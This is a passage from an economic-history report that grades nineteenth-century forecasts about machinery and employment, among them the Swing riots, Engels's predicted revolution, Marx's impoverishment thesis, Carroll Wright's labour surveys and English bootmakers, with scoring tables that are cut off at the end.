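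The riots began in Kent in August 1830. They became known by the name "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers. More than 3,000 incidents, including arson and looting, took place in 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The riots spread more widely than Luddism had. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

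Historians cite many other causes. The weather and harvest were poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Enclosure had taken away common land where labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Poor relief was under strain, Irish immigrants were competing for work, and soldiers had come home from the Napoleonic Wars.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of threshing machines on the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in official farming surveys, and compared the totals with the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those with none.

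This comparison could mislead if, for example, farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a kind of natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as those with no heavy soil, and about half as many riots. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil and those with light soil had been equally peaceful.

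By this method, each additional machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3. Missing records probably explain most of the excess. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If the same share of machines went unrecorded everywhere, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still a large effect. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through machines. Wheat farming might have made labourers restless in other ways, although light-soil parishes did not differ noticeably in poor relief or in the share of people working on farms.

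The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, and weaker where landowners had enclosed less land. These results are tentative because they rest on simple correlations, but they suggest that displaced workers were most likely to riot where they had no other way to make a living. If so, anyone predicting a national revolution also had to be right about how much other work there would be.

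The riots may have worked, at least for a while. A 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that new technology spread more slowly for decades in areas where people had rioted, but the published article omits this finding.

### Charles Knight's shilling book

The London publisher Charles Knight answered the rioters on behalf of the Society for the Diffusion of Useful Knowledge, a group of reformers who wanted cheap books for working people. He began with a penny pamphlet. History of Information quotes, with some doubt, an estimate that it sold 130,000 copies. In 1831 he followed the pamphlet with *The Results of Machinery*, a shilling book of about 200 pages.

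Knight used the book itself as his main example. History of Information reprints the passage, in which he calculates that a clerk would need ten days to copy the text by hand and that each copy would cost about £2. At that price he could sell perhaps 250 copies instead of 10,000, and papermakers, ink-makers and binders would have a fortieth of the work. Like Say, he also cited the invention of printing, which he claimed had come to employ at least a hundred times as many people as copying had. He added that when engravers had recently begun to use steel plates, which lasted twenty times as long as copper, people said the trade was finished, but cheap prints sold so well that there were now more engravers than ever.

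He concluded that machines have "sooner or later the like effects" in almost all trades. This is the compensation argument that Say and McCulloch had made, in a form that a labourer could follow. But Knight's examples were all goods that people buy much more of when the price falls. Threshing is a small part of the cost of a loaf, and people do not eat twice as much bread because it is slightly cheaper. A thresher who lost his winter work could not expect the threshing trade to grow and take him back. (A separate version of the book, *Cottage Evenings*, used examples more familiar to farm workers.)

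Knight was also vague about timing. In his account of printing, the new jobs appeared within "a year or two", but in general he claimed only that they would come "sooner or later". The timing was the most important part of the forecast for a worker who had to feed his family through the winter.

### Carlyle and Gaskell on the factory

In *Signs of the Times* (1829), the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle called the period "the Mechanical Age". He wrote that machines were driving artisans from their workshops and that wealth was collecting in fewer hands and "increasing the distance between the rich and the poor". But he was more interested in what machinery did to people's minds than in whether workers would find other jobs. He thought people had become "mechanical in head and in heart", and that they had lost faith in individual effort and relied on committees, institutions and new laws to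 improve them.

Nearly all of this describes 1829, so it cannot be graded as a forecast. Carlyle made fun of prophets, noting that people had been calling the country wrecked for fifty years, yet it had survived. Ten years later he was more worried. Chartism, a mass movement that began in 1838, demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot and four other changes to Parliament. *The "dark expounder" and the "melodious voice"* (Milne, 2007) quotes Carlyle's definition of it as "bitter discontent grown fierce and mad". In *Chartism* (1839), Carlyle argued that a new era always forces a change in how people live together, "if not peaceably, then by violence".

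Carlyle did not think the Chartists had the right remedy. According to The Victorian Web, he believed that all working people had the material for revolution in their hearts but that Chartism was starting to look "unpromising". He had predicted change, but when Parliament prepared to give many working men the vote in 1867, he opposed this peaceful reform and compared it to going over Niagara Falls.

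In *The Manufacturing Population of England* (1833), the Manchester surgeon Peter Gaskell blamed the condition of factory families on "the breaking up of households", not on poverty or the work itself. He wrote that these families mostly earned enough to live on. In domestic industry, a father had worked at home with his wife and children around him. In the mill they worked apart all day, and because the children earned their own wages, the home became little more than a lodging-house.

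Gaskell admitted that domestic industry was no paradise, but he made it sound healthier and better paid than it often was. He also overestimated how far factories would break up families. Using the 1851 census, the historian Michael Anderson found that most young mill workers in Preston, a cotton town, lived with their parents. Preston households also took in more relatives than rural ones did, though the census does not record how well these families got on.

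His forecast about work was bleaker. He wrote that employers rarely dismissed people when they improved their machines, but they stopped needing new workers. A hundred spinners could now do what would have taken 300 in 1806. Growing sales had made up for this so far, but sales would reach a limit once other countries built their own mills. Machines would then let one man do the work of ten or twenty, and labour would become "nearly worthless to the possessor". He expected the same in farming, and described a plough with which one man and a horse dug as many potatoes as thirty labourers.

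Gaskell called the condition of the workers a "slumbering volcano" and spent many pages on the possible catastrophe. But he also said, in a few lines, that it would be rash to predict the consequences, because another great industry might grow up as cotton had and need every worker it could get. Railways, engineering and shipbuilding soon created much of that demand for workers.

### Engels's revolution of 1852 or 1853

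Friedrich Engels was twenty-four when he published *Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, after 21 months in the country. He had come to Manchester to work in his family's cotton firm. He predicted that the next commercial crisis, in 1846 or 1847, would probably bring the repeal of the Corn Laws and the enactment of the Charter. He expected another crisis in 1852 or 1853. By then, he wrote, the English people would have had enough, and "a revolution will follow with which none hitherto known can be compared". He predicted that this war of the poor against the rich would be "the bloodiest ever waged".

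He got to this conclusion by considering two possible futures for British industry:

- American manufacturers, with their coal, iron and rivers, might beat the British within twenty years. Most British workers would then have no jobs, and would have to starve or rebel.
- Britain might keep its lead. Its factories would multiply, each crisis would be worse than the last, and large firms would ruin small ones. Almost the whole nation would become wage-earners facing a few millionaires, and would realize how easily they could take power.

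Engels did not expect either to continue to its end, because the crises would bring on the revolution first. He estimated the timing of these crises from the recent past, when trade had seemed to collapse about every five years. He also thought cheap bread would not help for long. Repealing the Corn Laws would raise wages and the demand for labour for a few years, but then the surplus of workers, especially Irish ones, would bring wages down again.

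Engels wrote that all this followed "with the greatest certainty" and that "prophecy is nowhere so easy as in England". He named Gaskell, Carlyle and *The Times* as support. Engels had learned from Carlyle, so their agreement was not independent. In his 1844 review *The Condition of England*, he called Carlyle's latest book the only one of the year worth reading. He also overstated Gaskell's certainty, reporting that Gaskell thought a revolution could "hardly fail to follow".

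The forecast was right at first. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, and a commercial crisis came in 1847. But Parliament never enacted the Charter as a whole, the next major crisis occurred in 1857, and there was no revolution. The lower middle class, which Engels thought was being ruined, had almost doubled its share of families since 1798.

### What Engels said later

Engels kept the forecast when he republished *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1892. In the new preface, he attributed it to "youthful ardour" and said it was surprising that so many of his prophecies had proved right. He corrected the length of the trade cycle from five years to ten. He also claimed to have predicted American competition correctly, though he admitted that he had expected it too early. This claim is fair, since American industry overtook Britain's before the end of the century, largely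 for the reasons he gave.

He thought the socialism of the Paris workers in 1848 had saved the English middle class by frightening the shopkeepers who had been supporting the Charter. Trade then revived. Afterwards, he said, only factory workers and members of the big trade unions became permanently better off. Other workers' gains were temporary, because machines and migrants from the countryside pushed unemployment back up. He described most working people as living in a state of misery "as low as ever, if not lower".

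Average real wages rose faster after 1860 than before, rather than falling back as they would have if that were true. A privileged minority could hardly have produced this rise alone. Farm labourers' wages rose too, partly because so many of them left for the towns.

*The Spectator* reviewed the new edition in September 1892 under the headline *A Communistic Prophet*, and suggested *The Vanity of Prophesying* as a better title for the book. It pointed out that wages had risen since the repeal of the Corn Laws and that the factory day had fallen from twelve hours to nine and a half. The reviewer also predicted that with more thrift and less drink, British workers would be about as well off as most people were ever likely to be. He called a social revolution in Germany "altogether inconceivable", but Germany had a revolution in 1918.

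### How Marx thought machinery would harm workers

Karl Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, when wages had been rising for a generation. In it he explained much more fully than Engels had how machines could make workers worse off, but he gave no date for a revolution.

1. Competition forces every employer to adopt machines, because those who don't will be undersold.
2. Employers therefore spend a growing share of their capital on machines and materials, and a shrinking share on wages.
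3. Demand for labour grows much more slowly than capital does. In Marx's example, a capital of £6,000 is half wages. It grows to £18,000, but by then only a fifth goes on wages. Capital has tripled, while the wage bill has risen from £3,000 to £3,600, or by 20 percent.
4. Displaced workers, young people and migrants from the countryside look for jobs faster than jobs appear. Marx called those without steady work the industrial reserve army.
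5. Their competition holds down wages and makes people with jobs accept longer and harder work, which leaves even fewer jobs for the rest.
6. In a boom, employers hire from the reserve and wages rise. Higher wages then cut into profits and encourage more machinery, which fills the reserve again.
7. Large firms absorb small ones, so wealth collects among fewer owners while the workers grow more numerous and better organized. Eventually they take over.

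Marx's argument is stronger than Ricardo's. Ricardo's employer converts his capital into machinery once and can rebuild his wage fund by saving, whereas Marx expected each round of saving to pay for more machines. Marx also differed from Malthus in attributing the surplus of workers to how employers invest, so that it would exist even if the birth rate were low.

The third step is the weak point. Marx chose the fall from a half to a fifth as an illustration, and a smaller fall would give a very different result. Machinery also makes machines cheaper to build, so an employer can equip each worker better without spending a larger share of his capital on equipment. Between 1860 and 1900 the average real wage in Britain rose by almost 90 percent while the workforce grew by more than half, so the total purchasing power of wages must have nearly tripled.

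Evidence of Marx's reserve army of labour is easier to find. At the London docks, crowds of men competed every morning for a few hours' work. Unemployment among trade unionists rose and fell much as Marx's cycle would suggest, but it did not trend upward, as it would have if the reserve had been growing.

### Poorer, or further behind?

Marx wrote that as capital accumulates, the worker's lot, "be his payment high or low, must grow worse", so he did not necessarily expect wages to fall. His readers have argued about this ever since. It helps to distinguish absolute impoverishment, in which workers can buy less than before, from relative impoverishment, in which they fall behind the owners of capital even if they can buy more.

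Suppose a country produces 100 sacks of wheat and its workers get 60. Later it produces 200 and they get 90. The workers have 50 percent more to eat, so they are not impoverished in absolute terms, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 45 percent.

As a forecast, absolute impoverishment was plainly wrong. Real wages kept rising, people lived longer, and most worked shorter hours than in the 1840s.

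Relative impoverishment is harder to judge because workers as a group kept pace in income but not in wealth. Labour's share of national income was about the same in 1900 as in Crafts's estimate for 1860. But Thomas Piketty estimates that the richest 1 percent's share of Britain's private wealth rose from roughly 60 percent in 1870 to 70 percent in 1910. A typical worker owned almost nothing at either date, while the fortunes at the top grew much larger.

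The answer also depends on the period. A prediction in 1800 that workers would fall behind would have been well supported by 1840, at least on Allen's account of Engels' pause. Marx and Engels built their theory largely on evidence from those decades.

### Did reform prevent a revolution?

Observers had reason to fear revolution. In November 1839 soldiers fired on armed Chartists at Newport in Wales and killed about twenty. In 1842 more than three million people signed the Chartist petition, and strikes spread across the industrial districts. On 10 April 1848, with much of Europe in revolt, the government stationed troops and special constables across London to meet a Chartist demonstration, which ended peacefully. The movement soon faded.

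Much of what the Chartists wanted then became law. Parliament dropped the property qualification for MPs in 1858 and introduced the secret ballot in 1872. The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in the towns, and the Act of 1884 extended this to the countryside, after which about three in five men could vote. Acts of 1871 and 1875 gave trade unions legal protection and allowed peaceful picketing. Engels remarked that the manufacturers had eventually enacted the Chartist programme they had opposed.

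The reforms of 1867 to 1884 came too late to explain why the revolution Engels expected by 1853 did not happen. Most working men could not vote until long after that date, and Chartism had collapsed well before they could. The reforms may have kept Britain calm later on.

Earlier concessions, such as the repeal of the Corn Laws and the Ten Hours Act of 1847, are better candidates. But Engels had already included repeal in his forecast and thought it might at most delay the next crisis. He also wrote that "even a general reform of the bourgeoisie, would not help matters". The claim that reform saved Britain therefore contradicts his view.

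The best argument that reform helped to keep the peace rests on the 1832 Reform Act, which gave the vote to much of the middle class. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the Act to the Swing riots. In 1848 many shopkeepers and clerks volunteered as special constables, whereas in Paris people like them had helped to bring down the king. Restraint may also have helped. The Peel Web's *Thomas Carlyle on the 'Condition of England Question'* describes how Lord John Russell, the Home Secretary, played down the early Chartist disturbances and delayed arrests for as long as he could. Both the Act and Russell's restraint came before Engels's book, so if they helped to keep the peace, he misjudged their effect.

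Other evidence suggests that he exaggerated the danger from machinery in particular. The revolutions of 1848 broke out in Paris, Vienna, Berlin and the Italian cities, where far fewer people worked with machines than in Lancashire. Britain and Belgium, probably the two most industrial countries in Europe, had no revolution. Chartism was strongest in 1839, 1842 and 1848, when trade was bad or food was expensive, and lost support when work returned. This fits the evidence from the Swing riots, where machines caused less unrest if there were other jobs nearby.

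Voth instead argues, in an American Economic Association article about the study, that societies need good welfare systems to get through technological change peacefully. He may be right, but his estimates measure the effects of nearby towns and enclosed land, not of poor relief. England already had poor relief in 1830, and many labourers resented how it worked.

Rising employment and wages after 1848 probably did more than new laws to keep the peace, though reform helped by keeping the middle class on the government's side. There is no good evidence that Parliament acted on Engels's warning, which did not appear in English until the 1880s. This report therefore grades his forecast by the same standard as the others.

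### How the forecasts scored

Gaskell and Marx made claims about the long run, so the table judges them in 1914.

| Forecast | Judged at | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 1831: in almost all trades, machines will lower prices and employ more people | 1861 | partly right | not scorable | not scorable | partly right |
| Gaskell, 1833: machines will make labour nearly worthless | 1914 | wrong | wrong | not scorable | partly right |
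| Carlyle, 1839: change must come, peaceably or by violence | 1869 | right | not scorable | not scorable | partly right |
| Engels, 1845: Corn Law repeal and the Charter by 1847 | 1847 | partly right | not scorable | partly right | partly right |
| Engels, 1845: American industry will defeat Britain's within twenty years | 1865 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Engels, 1845: an unprecedented revolution by 1853 | 1853 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
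| Marx, 1867, read as absolute impoverishment | 1914 | wrong | not scorable | not scorable | partly right |
| Marx, 1867, read as relative impoverishment | 1914 | partly right | not scorable | not scorable | partly right |

Carlyle's grade for direction is weak evidence of accuracy, because his forecast allowed for both peaceful and violent change and could hardly have been wrong. Knight's grade is lower because he applied his claim to "almost all trades", and it fits printing and cotton but not hand spinning or threshing.

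A forecast of no revolution would have been more accurate than Engels's, but it would have taken little skill, since England had not had a revolution since 1688. Engels seems to have reasoned from France, which had overthrown a king as recently as 1830. For wages, assuming that the trend would continue would have produced a much better forecast than Marx's in 1867. The same method would have helped Gaskell little in 1833, because average real wages had barely grown for thirty years and were just starting to rise.

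## Forecasts in the late nineteenth century, 1870–1900

By the time Marx published *Capital*, most other economists were losing interest in whether machines would impoverish workers. Mokyr and colleagues find that the "machinery question" had largely disappeared from non-Marxist economics by the late nineteenth century, because living standards were undeniably rising. The public was more worried. Prices and profits slumped after 1873, strikes spread, and Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a novel about a man who wakes in the year 2000 to find the state running all industry, was one of the era's best-sellers. Much of the argument had moved to the United States, where factories were mechanizing quickly and a government office had started to collect figures on how machines affected work.

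### Three confident economists

In *Principles of Political Economy* (1886), Simon Newcomb, an astronomer who also wrote on economics, conceded that machines had taken much of the work of "class after class of men". Yet he wrote that the labourer earned more than he had a century before and was "as fully employed as he ever was". He found no case in history of machinery causing "a general and permanent fall of wages".

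The claim is true, but its truth depends heavily on the words "general" and "permanent". The handloom weavers don't count against it because they were one trade, and Engels' pause doesn't count because it ended. The claim also describes the past, so it becomes a forecast only if one assumes that the future will be similar. 1886 was an odd year to call workers fully employed, since the American economy was just coming out of a slump.

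David Wells, a former federal tax official, wrote a book about the economic troubles since 1873. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, quote his view that labour-saving inventions had largely prompted the growing number of strikes, and that the slump was worst in the countries with the most machinery. But he also saw "little evidence thus far that labor has been disturbed or depressed" by machines. He reconciled these views by distinguishing the workers who lost their trades, whom he pitied, from labour as a whole. He expected the displaced workers to find other occupations eventually, but thought the owners of outdated machines would do worse because their capital was destroyed.

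Wells had much more evidence than the economists of the 1820s. Since 1870, the price of American glass tableware had fallen by 70 to 80 percent, while glassworkers' wages had risen by 70 to 100 percent. On the Illinois Central Railroad, the cost of running a locomotive one mile fell from 26.5 cents in 1857 to 13.9 cents in 1886, but the pay of its engineer and fireman rose from 4.5 to 5.5 cents. In thirty-three cities, the number of employed industrial workers grew from 1,146,000 in January 1885 to 1,450,000 in March 1887.

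Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The city figures start near the bottom of the slump, so they mostly measure recovery. The wage figures cover people who still had jobs in glassworks and on railways, and leave out anyone who had lost work to machines.

His comparison of American cotton mills in 1831 and 1880 is more useful. Each worker produced nearly four times as much by 1880, and wages were 80 percent higher. Cotton consumption per head rose from 5.9 to 13.9 pounds a year, and the population grew 3.9-fold, so total consumption rose about ninefold. If American mills supplied the same share of that cotton at both dates, they needed about 2.3 times as many workers in 1880 but employed a smaller share of the population.

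Wells made his worst mistake when he repeated an estimate that the British cotton industry had employed only 5,200 spinners and 2,700 weavers when Richard Arkwright began work on his machines, compared with 320,000 people in 1787. These figures made mechanization look almost painless, because so few people had jobs to lose. But they left out wool and flax, which employed most of the 700,000 hand spinners that Schneider counts.

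In 1896 Arthur Hadley, later president of Yale, took up the complaint that machinery "displaces a large amount of human labor". Mokyr and colleagues quote his reply that employment had grown conspicuously "in those lines where improvements in machinery have been greatest". This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a machine must shrink the industry that adopts it, but it is a poor test of displacement, because a growing factory industry may have taken its customers from hand workers in other places or in trades that no longer exist.

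The best-known American dissenter was Henry George, whose *Progress and Poverty* appeared in 1879. In a passage reprinted on Teaching American History's *The Paradox of Capitalist Growth*, he argued that the century's huge gain in productive power had "no tendency to extirpate poverty" and "simply widens the gulf" between rich and poor. He blamed landowners, who he thought took the gains as rent. American wealth did become more concentrated over the next thirty years. But the economist Albert Rees estimated that factory workers' real wages rose by about 37 percent between 1890 and 1914, so rent did not absorb the gains.

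### Carroll Wright's report on the slump

Carroll Wright became the first head of the US Bureau of Labor in January 1885, with little training in labour statistics. By 1900 he was the most widely known and respected social scientist in the country, according to *Carroll Wright*, a chapter of the agency's official history.

His first annual report, in 1886, was about industrial depressions. *America's Workmen*, a newspaper story about the report's completion, gives his estimate that about 5 percent of the country's factories, mines and similar establishments stood idle throughout 1885. The headline put the number of men out of work at nearly a million.

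Wright thought machinery was part of the explanation, and he asked manufacturers how much labour it saved them. The table gives some of their answers, which he published in the report and in an 1895 book.

| Product | With machines | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Musket stocks, turned and fitted in a day | 125–150 by three workers | 1 by one worker |
| Women's boots and shoes, same output | 100 workers | 500 workers |
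| Farm implements, same output | 600 workers | 2,145 workers |
| One carriage | 12 days' labour | 35 days' labour |

Wright described the third row as a loss of labour to 1,545 men. But the factory had probably never employed those men, and could not have sold so many ploughs at the price of hand-made ones. The figures measure how much labour the output at the time would have taken by old methods, not how many jobs machines destroyed. Wright later guessed that the United States, which then had about 68 million people including children, would need 50 to 100 million workers to produce its goods by hand.

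The 1886 report also forecast slower growth. It argued that the leading industrial countries had already built most of the railways, canals, docks and factories they needed. New processes would help, but they would not allow growth like that of the previous fifty years. Prices would stay low, "the day of large profits is probably past", and the existing industrial countries could expect "intensive, but not extensive, development of industry".

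This forecast looked reasonable for about ten years, because prices kept falling until 1896 and a worse depression began in 1893, which bankrupted many railroads. Then the forecast failed badly. The American railway network grew from about 136,000 miles in 1886 to more than 250,000 in 1914. Steel output grew about twelvefold by 1913, and total manufacturing output roughly tripled. The number of wage-earners in manufacturing rose from 2.7 million in 1880 to about 7 million in 1914. Even prices were about a fifth higher in 1914 than in 1886.

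Wright's mistake resembles the one the classical economists made about land. He listed the kinds of equipment that existed, saw that rich countries had plenty of each, and concluded that there was little left to invest in. Power stations, electric trams, telephone networks and car factories were missing from the list because they hardly existed yet.

He seems to have realized some of this himself. In 1895 he wrote that wider study had changed his earlier conclusions about machinery, and he now gave as much attention to the jobs it created as to those it displaced. He argued that the telegraph and telephone employed thousands of people without having displaced anybody. More than 30,000 people had found work in nickel-plating within about six years of its introduction. His attention to new occupations was an advance on Ricardo and Mill, who had given them little thought.

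His statistics were less careful. He calculated that between 1860 and 1890 the number of Americans with an occupation grew by 176 percent and the population by only 99 percent. But the 1860 census recorded occupations only for free people, so his figures for that year included nearly four million enslaved people in the population but not in the workforce. His comparison for 1870 to 1890 avoids this problem and still shows the workforce growing faster than the population, by 82 percent against 62 percent.

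Wright took roughly the position Mill had taken in 1848, but supported it with better examples. He did not think workers had received a fair share of the benefits compared with the owners of capital, but he still called machinery the friend of man, especially of man as a member of society rather than as an individual.

### The survey of hand and machine labour

In 1894 Congress asked Wright's office to properly investigate the effects of machinery while people who remembered the old methods were still alive. The office published the results in 1899 as its annual report for 1898, titled *Hand and Machine Labor*.

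Wright's agents compared pairs of producers that made the same article, one by traditional methods and the other in a mechanized factory. They covered 672 articles, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each, they listed every task in order, with the workers who did it, their tools, the source of power, the hours and the labour cost. Making 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes took 72 tasks by hand and 173 in the factory, where 80 of the tasks used steam power. The shoemaker carved a wooden last to fit each customer, which took 54 minutes a pair, or about 91 hours for the batch. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs.

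Wright found the volumes too detailed to summarize. He wrote in 1900 that "no aggregation can be made", although a summary would have been extremely valuable. More than a century later, Atack and colleagues digitized the volumes and analysed 610 of the manufactures. On average, machine production took about one-seventh as long as hand production. This was a bigger saving than the 80 percent Wright had reported for boots in 1886, so the manufacturers who supplied his early figures had not obviously exaggerated.

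The factories dropped only about 4 percent of the old tasks. They carried over two-thirds one for one, often done by machine, and split, merged or rearranged the rest. About a third of all factory tasks were new, such as tending the steam engine, supervising workers and inspecting the goods.

Atack and colleagues argue that the new tasks raised the demand for labour. These tasks took up 16 percent of working time in machine production, while the abandoned tasks had taken up only 3 percent in hand production. But these are shares of very different totals. Output that took 100 hours by hand, including about 3 hours on the abandoned tasks, took only about 14 hours in the factory, including a little over 2 on the new tasks. The new tasks therefore needed less labour than the abandoned ones had, unless output grew.

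The stronger argument that mechanization need not reduce total work is that output grew enormously. If machinery cuts the labor needed for each unit to one-seventh, an industry has to sell seven times as much to keep its total hours of work the same. Many industries did, and manufacturing came to employ a larger share of American workers than before.

The survey also shows that factories divided labour more finely. The typical worker did two of the listed tasks in hand production but only one in a factory. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023) uses the same records and finds that powered machines made work less skilled, but account for only 7 to 15 percent of the loss of skill. The division of labour probably explains more of it, as Babbage would have expected.

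The survey has serious limits as evidence about jobs. Wright's agents did not choose producers at random, and for thirteen articles they had to go abroad to find hand producers. When a craftsman made only a small batch, they scaled up his time to match the factory's larger one, although he might have worked differently on a large order. They recorded nothing about prices or sales. The survey therefore measures very well how much labour a machine saved on each article, but it cannot show what happened to the jobs of craftsmen such as shoemakers.

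### What happened to the English bootmakers

England had about 220,000 bootmakers at the 1851 census, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. They worked by hand, and many knew the whole trade. The first threat was a sewing machine strong enough to stitch leather uppers. With the new methods, a worker could eventually produce more than four times as much.

Organized bootmakers kept the machine out of England in 1855, but employers were using it by 1858. In at least one district, thousands of workers stayed on strike for more than a year to stop it. They presumably expected the machine to take their living, since they gave up a year's wages to keep it out, though a strike is only indirect evidence of a forecast.

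Until recently nobody could check this well, because historians sorted the census into about 800 industry-level occupations. A man who made whole boots by hand and a woman who ran a sewing machine both counted as bootmakers. The economic historian Hillary Vipond went back to people's own descriptions of their work. Vipond (2022), in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, finds about 15,000 different occupations in them, so one can often tell which task a person did.

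She applied the method to more than 170 million individual records from the full British censuses of 1851 to 1911. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* reprints the abstract of the resulting paper. In English bootmaking, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. The industry still employed about 213,000 people in 1911.

If Wright's American figure of an 80 percent saving had applied to England's 220,000 bootmakers, about 176,000 jobs would have been lost. That is close to the number of craft jobs that disappeared, but it does not account for the nearly equal number of new ones. Total employment in the trade stayed stable while England's population roughly doubled in those sixty years. If bootmaking had grown with the population, it would have employed about 440,000 people, so the trade declined greatly relative to the population.

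Vipond found that bootmakers already in the trade rarely lost their work, and that the craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. Historians can distinguish dismissals from a fall in recruitment by comparing successive censuses, since dismissals reduce the number of workers at all ages, while a lack of recruits raises their average age. She attributes the result to slow adoption of the machines and persistent demand for boots. By the second half of the century, young men also had more alternatives than a weaver's son had in 1820.

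The finding probably describes men better than women. Women called binders had sewn the uppers together by hand throughout England. Vipond (2020), in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, reported that nearly every county lost 90 percent of its binders after 1858. Women also got most of the new jobs as sewing machinists, but these were concentrated in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, and a binder in Devon, especially a married one, could hardly move there alone. At that stage Vipond estimated that about 30,000 women had become technologically unemployed and that 110,000 men had been displaced. Her later conclusion is much more reassuring, but the evidence for it is weakest for married women, who were most at risk, because the census recorded their paid work erratically.

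A more general problem is that the census recorded what people called themselves every ten years, but not what they earned or how much work they had. A bootmaker who lost his best customers to the factories and lived on repairs would still appear as a bootmaker. A similar count would not have shown the ruin of the handloom weavers before 1830. Bootmakers probably fared better, since their craft was losing recruits while handloom weaving had kept gaining them, but proving this would require evidence of their earnings.

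The strikers of the 1850s were therefore right that machines would eliminate most of their kind of work, though any fears they had for their own jobs were mostly mistaken. Their sons had more reason to worry about the trade and so chose not to enter it.

### Printers and the Linotype

Hand compositors set type by picking metal letters out of a case one at a time. On the Linotype, which the *New York Tribune* began using in 1886, an operator worked a keyboard and the machine cast each line of type in hot metal. One operator could do the work of three or more hand compositors, and many printers feared that most people in the trade would lose their livelihoods.

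The American printers' union chose not to fight the Linotype and asked employers to hire union compositors to run it, at wages no lower than for hand work. The economist George Barnett later found in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) that the machine had caused much less displacement than printers had feared. Cheaper typesetting led publishers to print more, and a good compositor's knowledge of spelling, punctuation and layout was still useful at the keyboard. The union's membership more than doubled between 1890 and 1914, although part of that growth came from recruiting printers who already had jobs.

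Printers feared that the new machine would displace skilled workers, as Ure had hoped the self-acting mule would. Both overlooked that a union could secure the new work for its own members, which happened in both trades.

### Railways and the demand for horses

This section includes one older forecast because it took most of the century to test. In his 1857 biography of the railway engineer George Stephenson, Samuel Smiles recalled that opponents of the first railways had warned that horses would no longer be needed and would die out, and that farmers would be unable to sell their oats and hay. Smiles was celebrating Stephenson's victory and had good reason to pick the silliest objections, so this view may not have been common.

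Railways ruined long-distance coaching, often within a few years of a line opening. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and there were soon far more of both. Cabs, omnibuses and delivery carts multiplied, and the railway companies kept large stables. On farms alone, American census-takers counted 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 21.5 million in 1900, a fivefold increase that slightly outpaced human population growth. Wright noticed the effect on jobs and claimed that the railways had probably not displaced "a single coachman". This is surely wrong for men who drove stage-coaches between cities, but there was more work for drivers as a group.

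Then motor vehicles arrived, and they could go from door to door as horses did. London's largest bus company ran its last horse bus in 1911. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at over 26 million during the First World War and had fallen to about 3 million by 1960.

Critics of the railways forecast that trains would reduce the number of horses, but the number grew between 1840 and 1910, so the forecast became more wrong each decade. Trains replaced horses on one part of a journey and increased the demand for them on the rest. Lorries later replaced them on the whole journey, so the decline in horses by 1960 does not show that the critics were right about railways but early. The seventy years of growth were good evidence about the effect of railways but no evidence about the effect of lorries.

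### Scores for the late nineteenth century

Newcomb and Hadley described the past, so their grades apply to the forecast that the same pattern would continue. The bootmakers' grades are based on a prediction inferred from their strikes.

| Forecast | Judged at | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of railways, 1820s: nobody will need horses | 1850s | wrong | wrong | not scorable | wrong |
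| Bootmakers, 1855–58: the sewing machine will take their living | 1885–88 | partly right | not scorable | not scorable | partly right |
| George, 1879: greater productive power will not reduce poverty and will widen the gulf | 1909 | partly right | not scorable | not scorable | wrong |
| Newcomb, 1886: machinery causes no general, permanent fall in wages | 1914 | right | not scorable | not scorable | not scorable |
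| Wright, 1886: no room for industrial growth like that of the last fifty years | 1914 | wrong | wrong | not scorable | wrong |
| Wells, 1889: displaced labour will eventually find other occupations | 1914 | right | not scorable | not scorable | right |
| Printers, about 1890: the Linotype will ruin most compositors | 1914 | partly right | wrong | not scorable | partly right |
| Hadley, 1896: employment grows where machinery improves most | 1914 | right | not scorable | not scorable | not scorable |

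Because Wells wrote "eventually," the high unemployment of the mid-1890s did not refute his forecast, though anyone judging it then would have had doubts. By most estimates, more than a tenth of American workers were unemployed in those years, but the rate was back to around 5 percent by 1900. Wright's forecast, by contrast, would have looked better in 1896 than it did later, and would have been rated "partly right" for direction at that time.

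Newcomb, Wells and Hadley were right, but their forecasts required little foresight. Wages and employment had been growing for decades, and a forecast that this would continue would have earned the same grades. Wright had the same long record and more statistics than any of them, but he did worse because he gave more weight to a few bad years than to the fifty good years before them.

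## Which forecasters and which kinds of reasoning did well

The table below lists all 49 graded forecasts. R means right, P partly right, and W wrong, and a dash means not scorable. Eight of the economists' claims have two grades for direction, the first after thirty years and the second in 1914.

Two timing grades are new. Say gets W because the job losses he expected to be brief lasted decades. Ricardo gets P for "soon" because employment and average wages grew within thirty years, but the ruined trades never recovered.

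| Forecaster | Type | Claim | Judged at | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancashire spinners, 1780 | worker | total loss of employment | 1810 | P | W | – | P |
| Croppers, c. 1802–12 | worker | machines will take their living | 1832–42 | R | – | – | R |
| Yorkshire clothiers, 1806 | worker | factories will root out the domestic system | 1914 | R | R | – | R |
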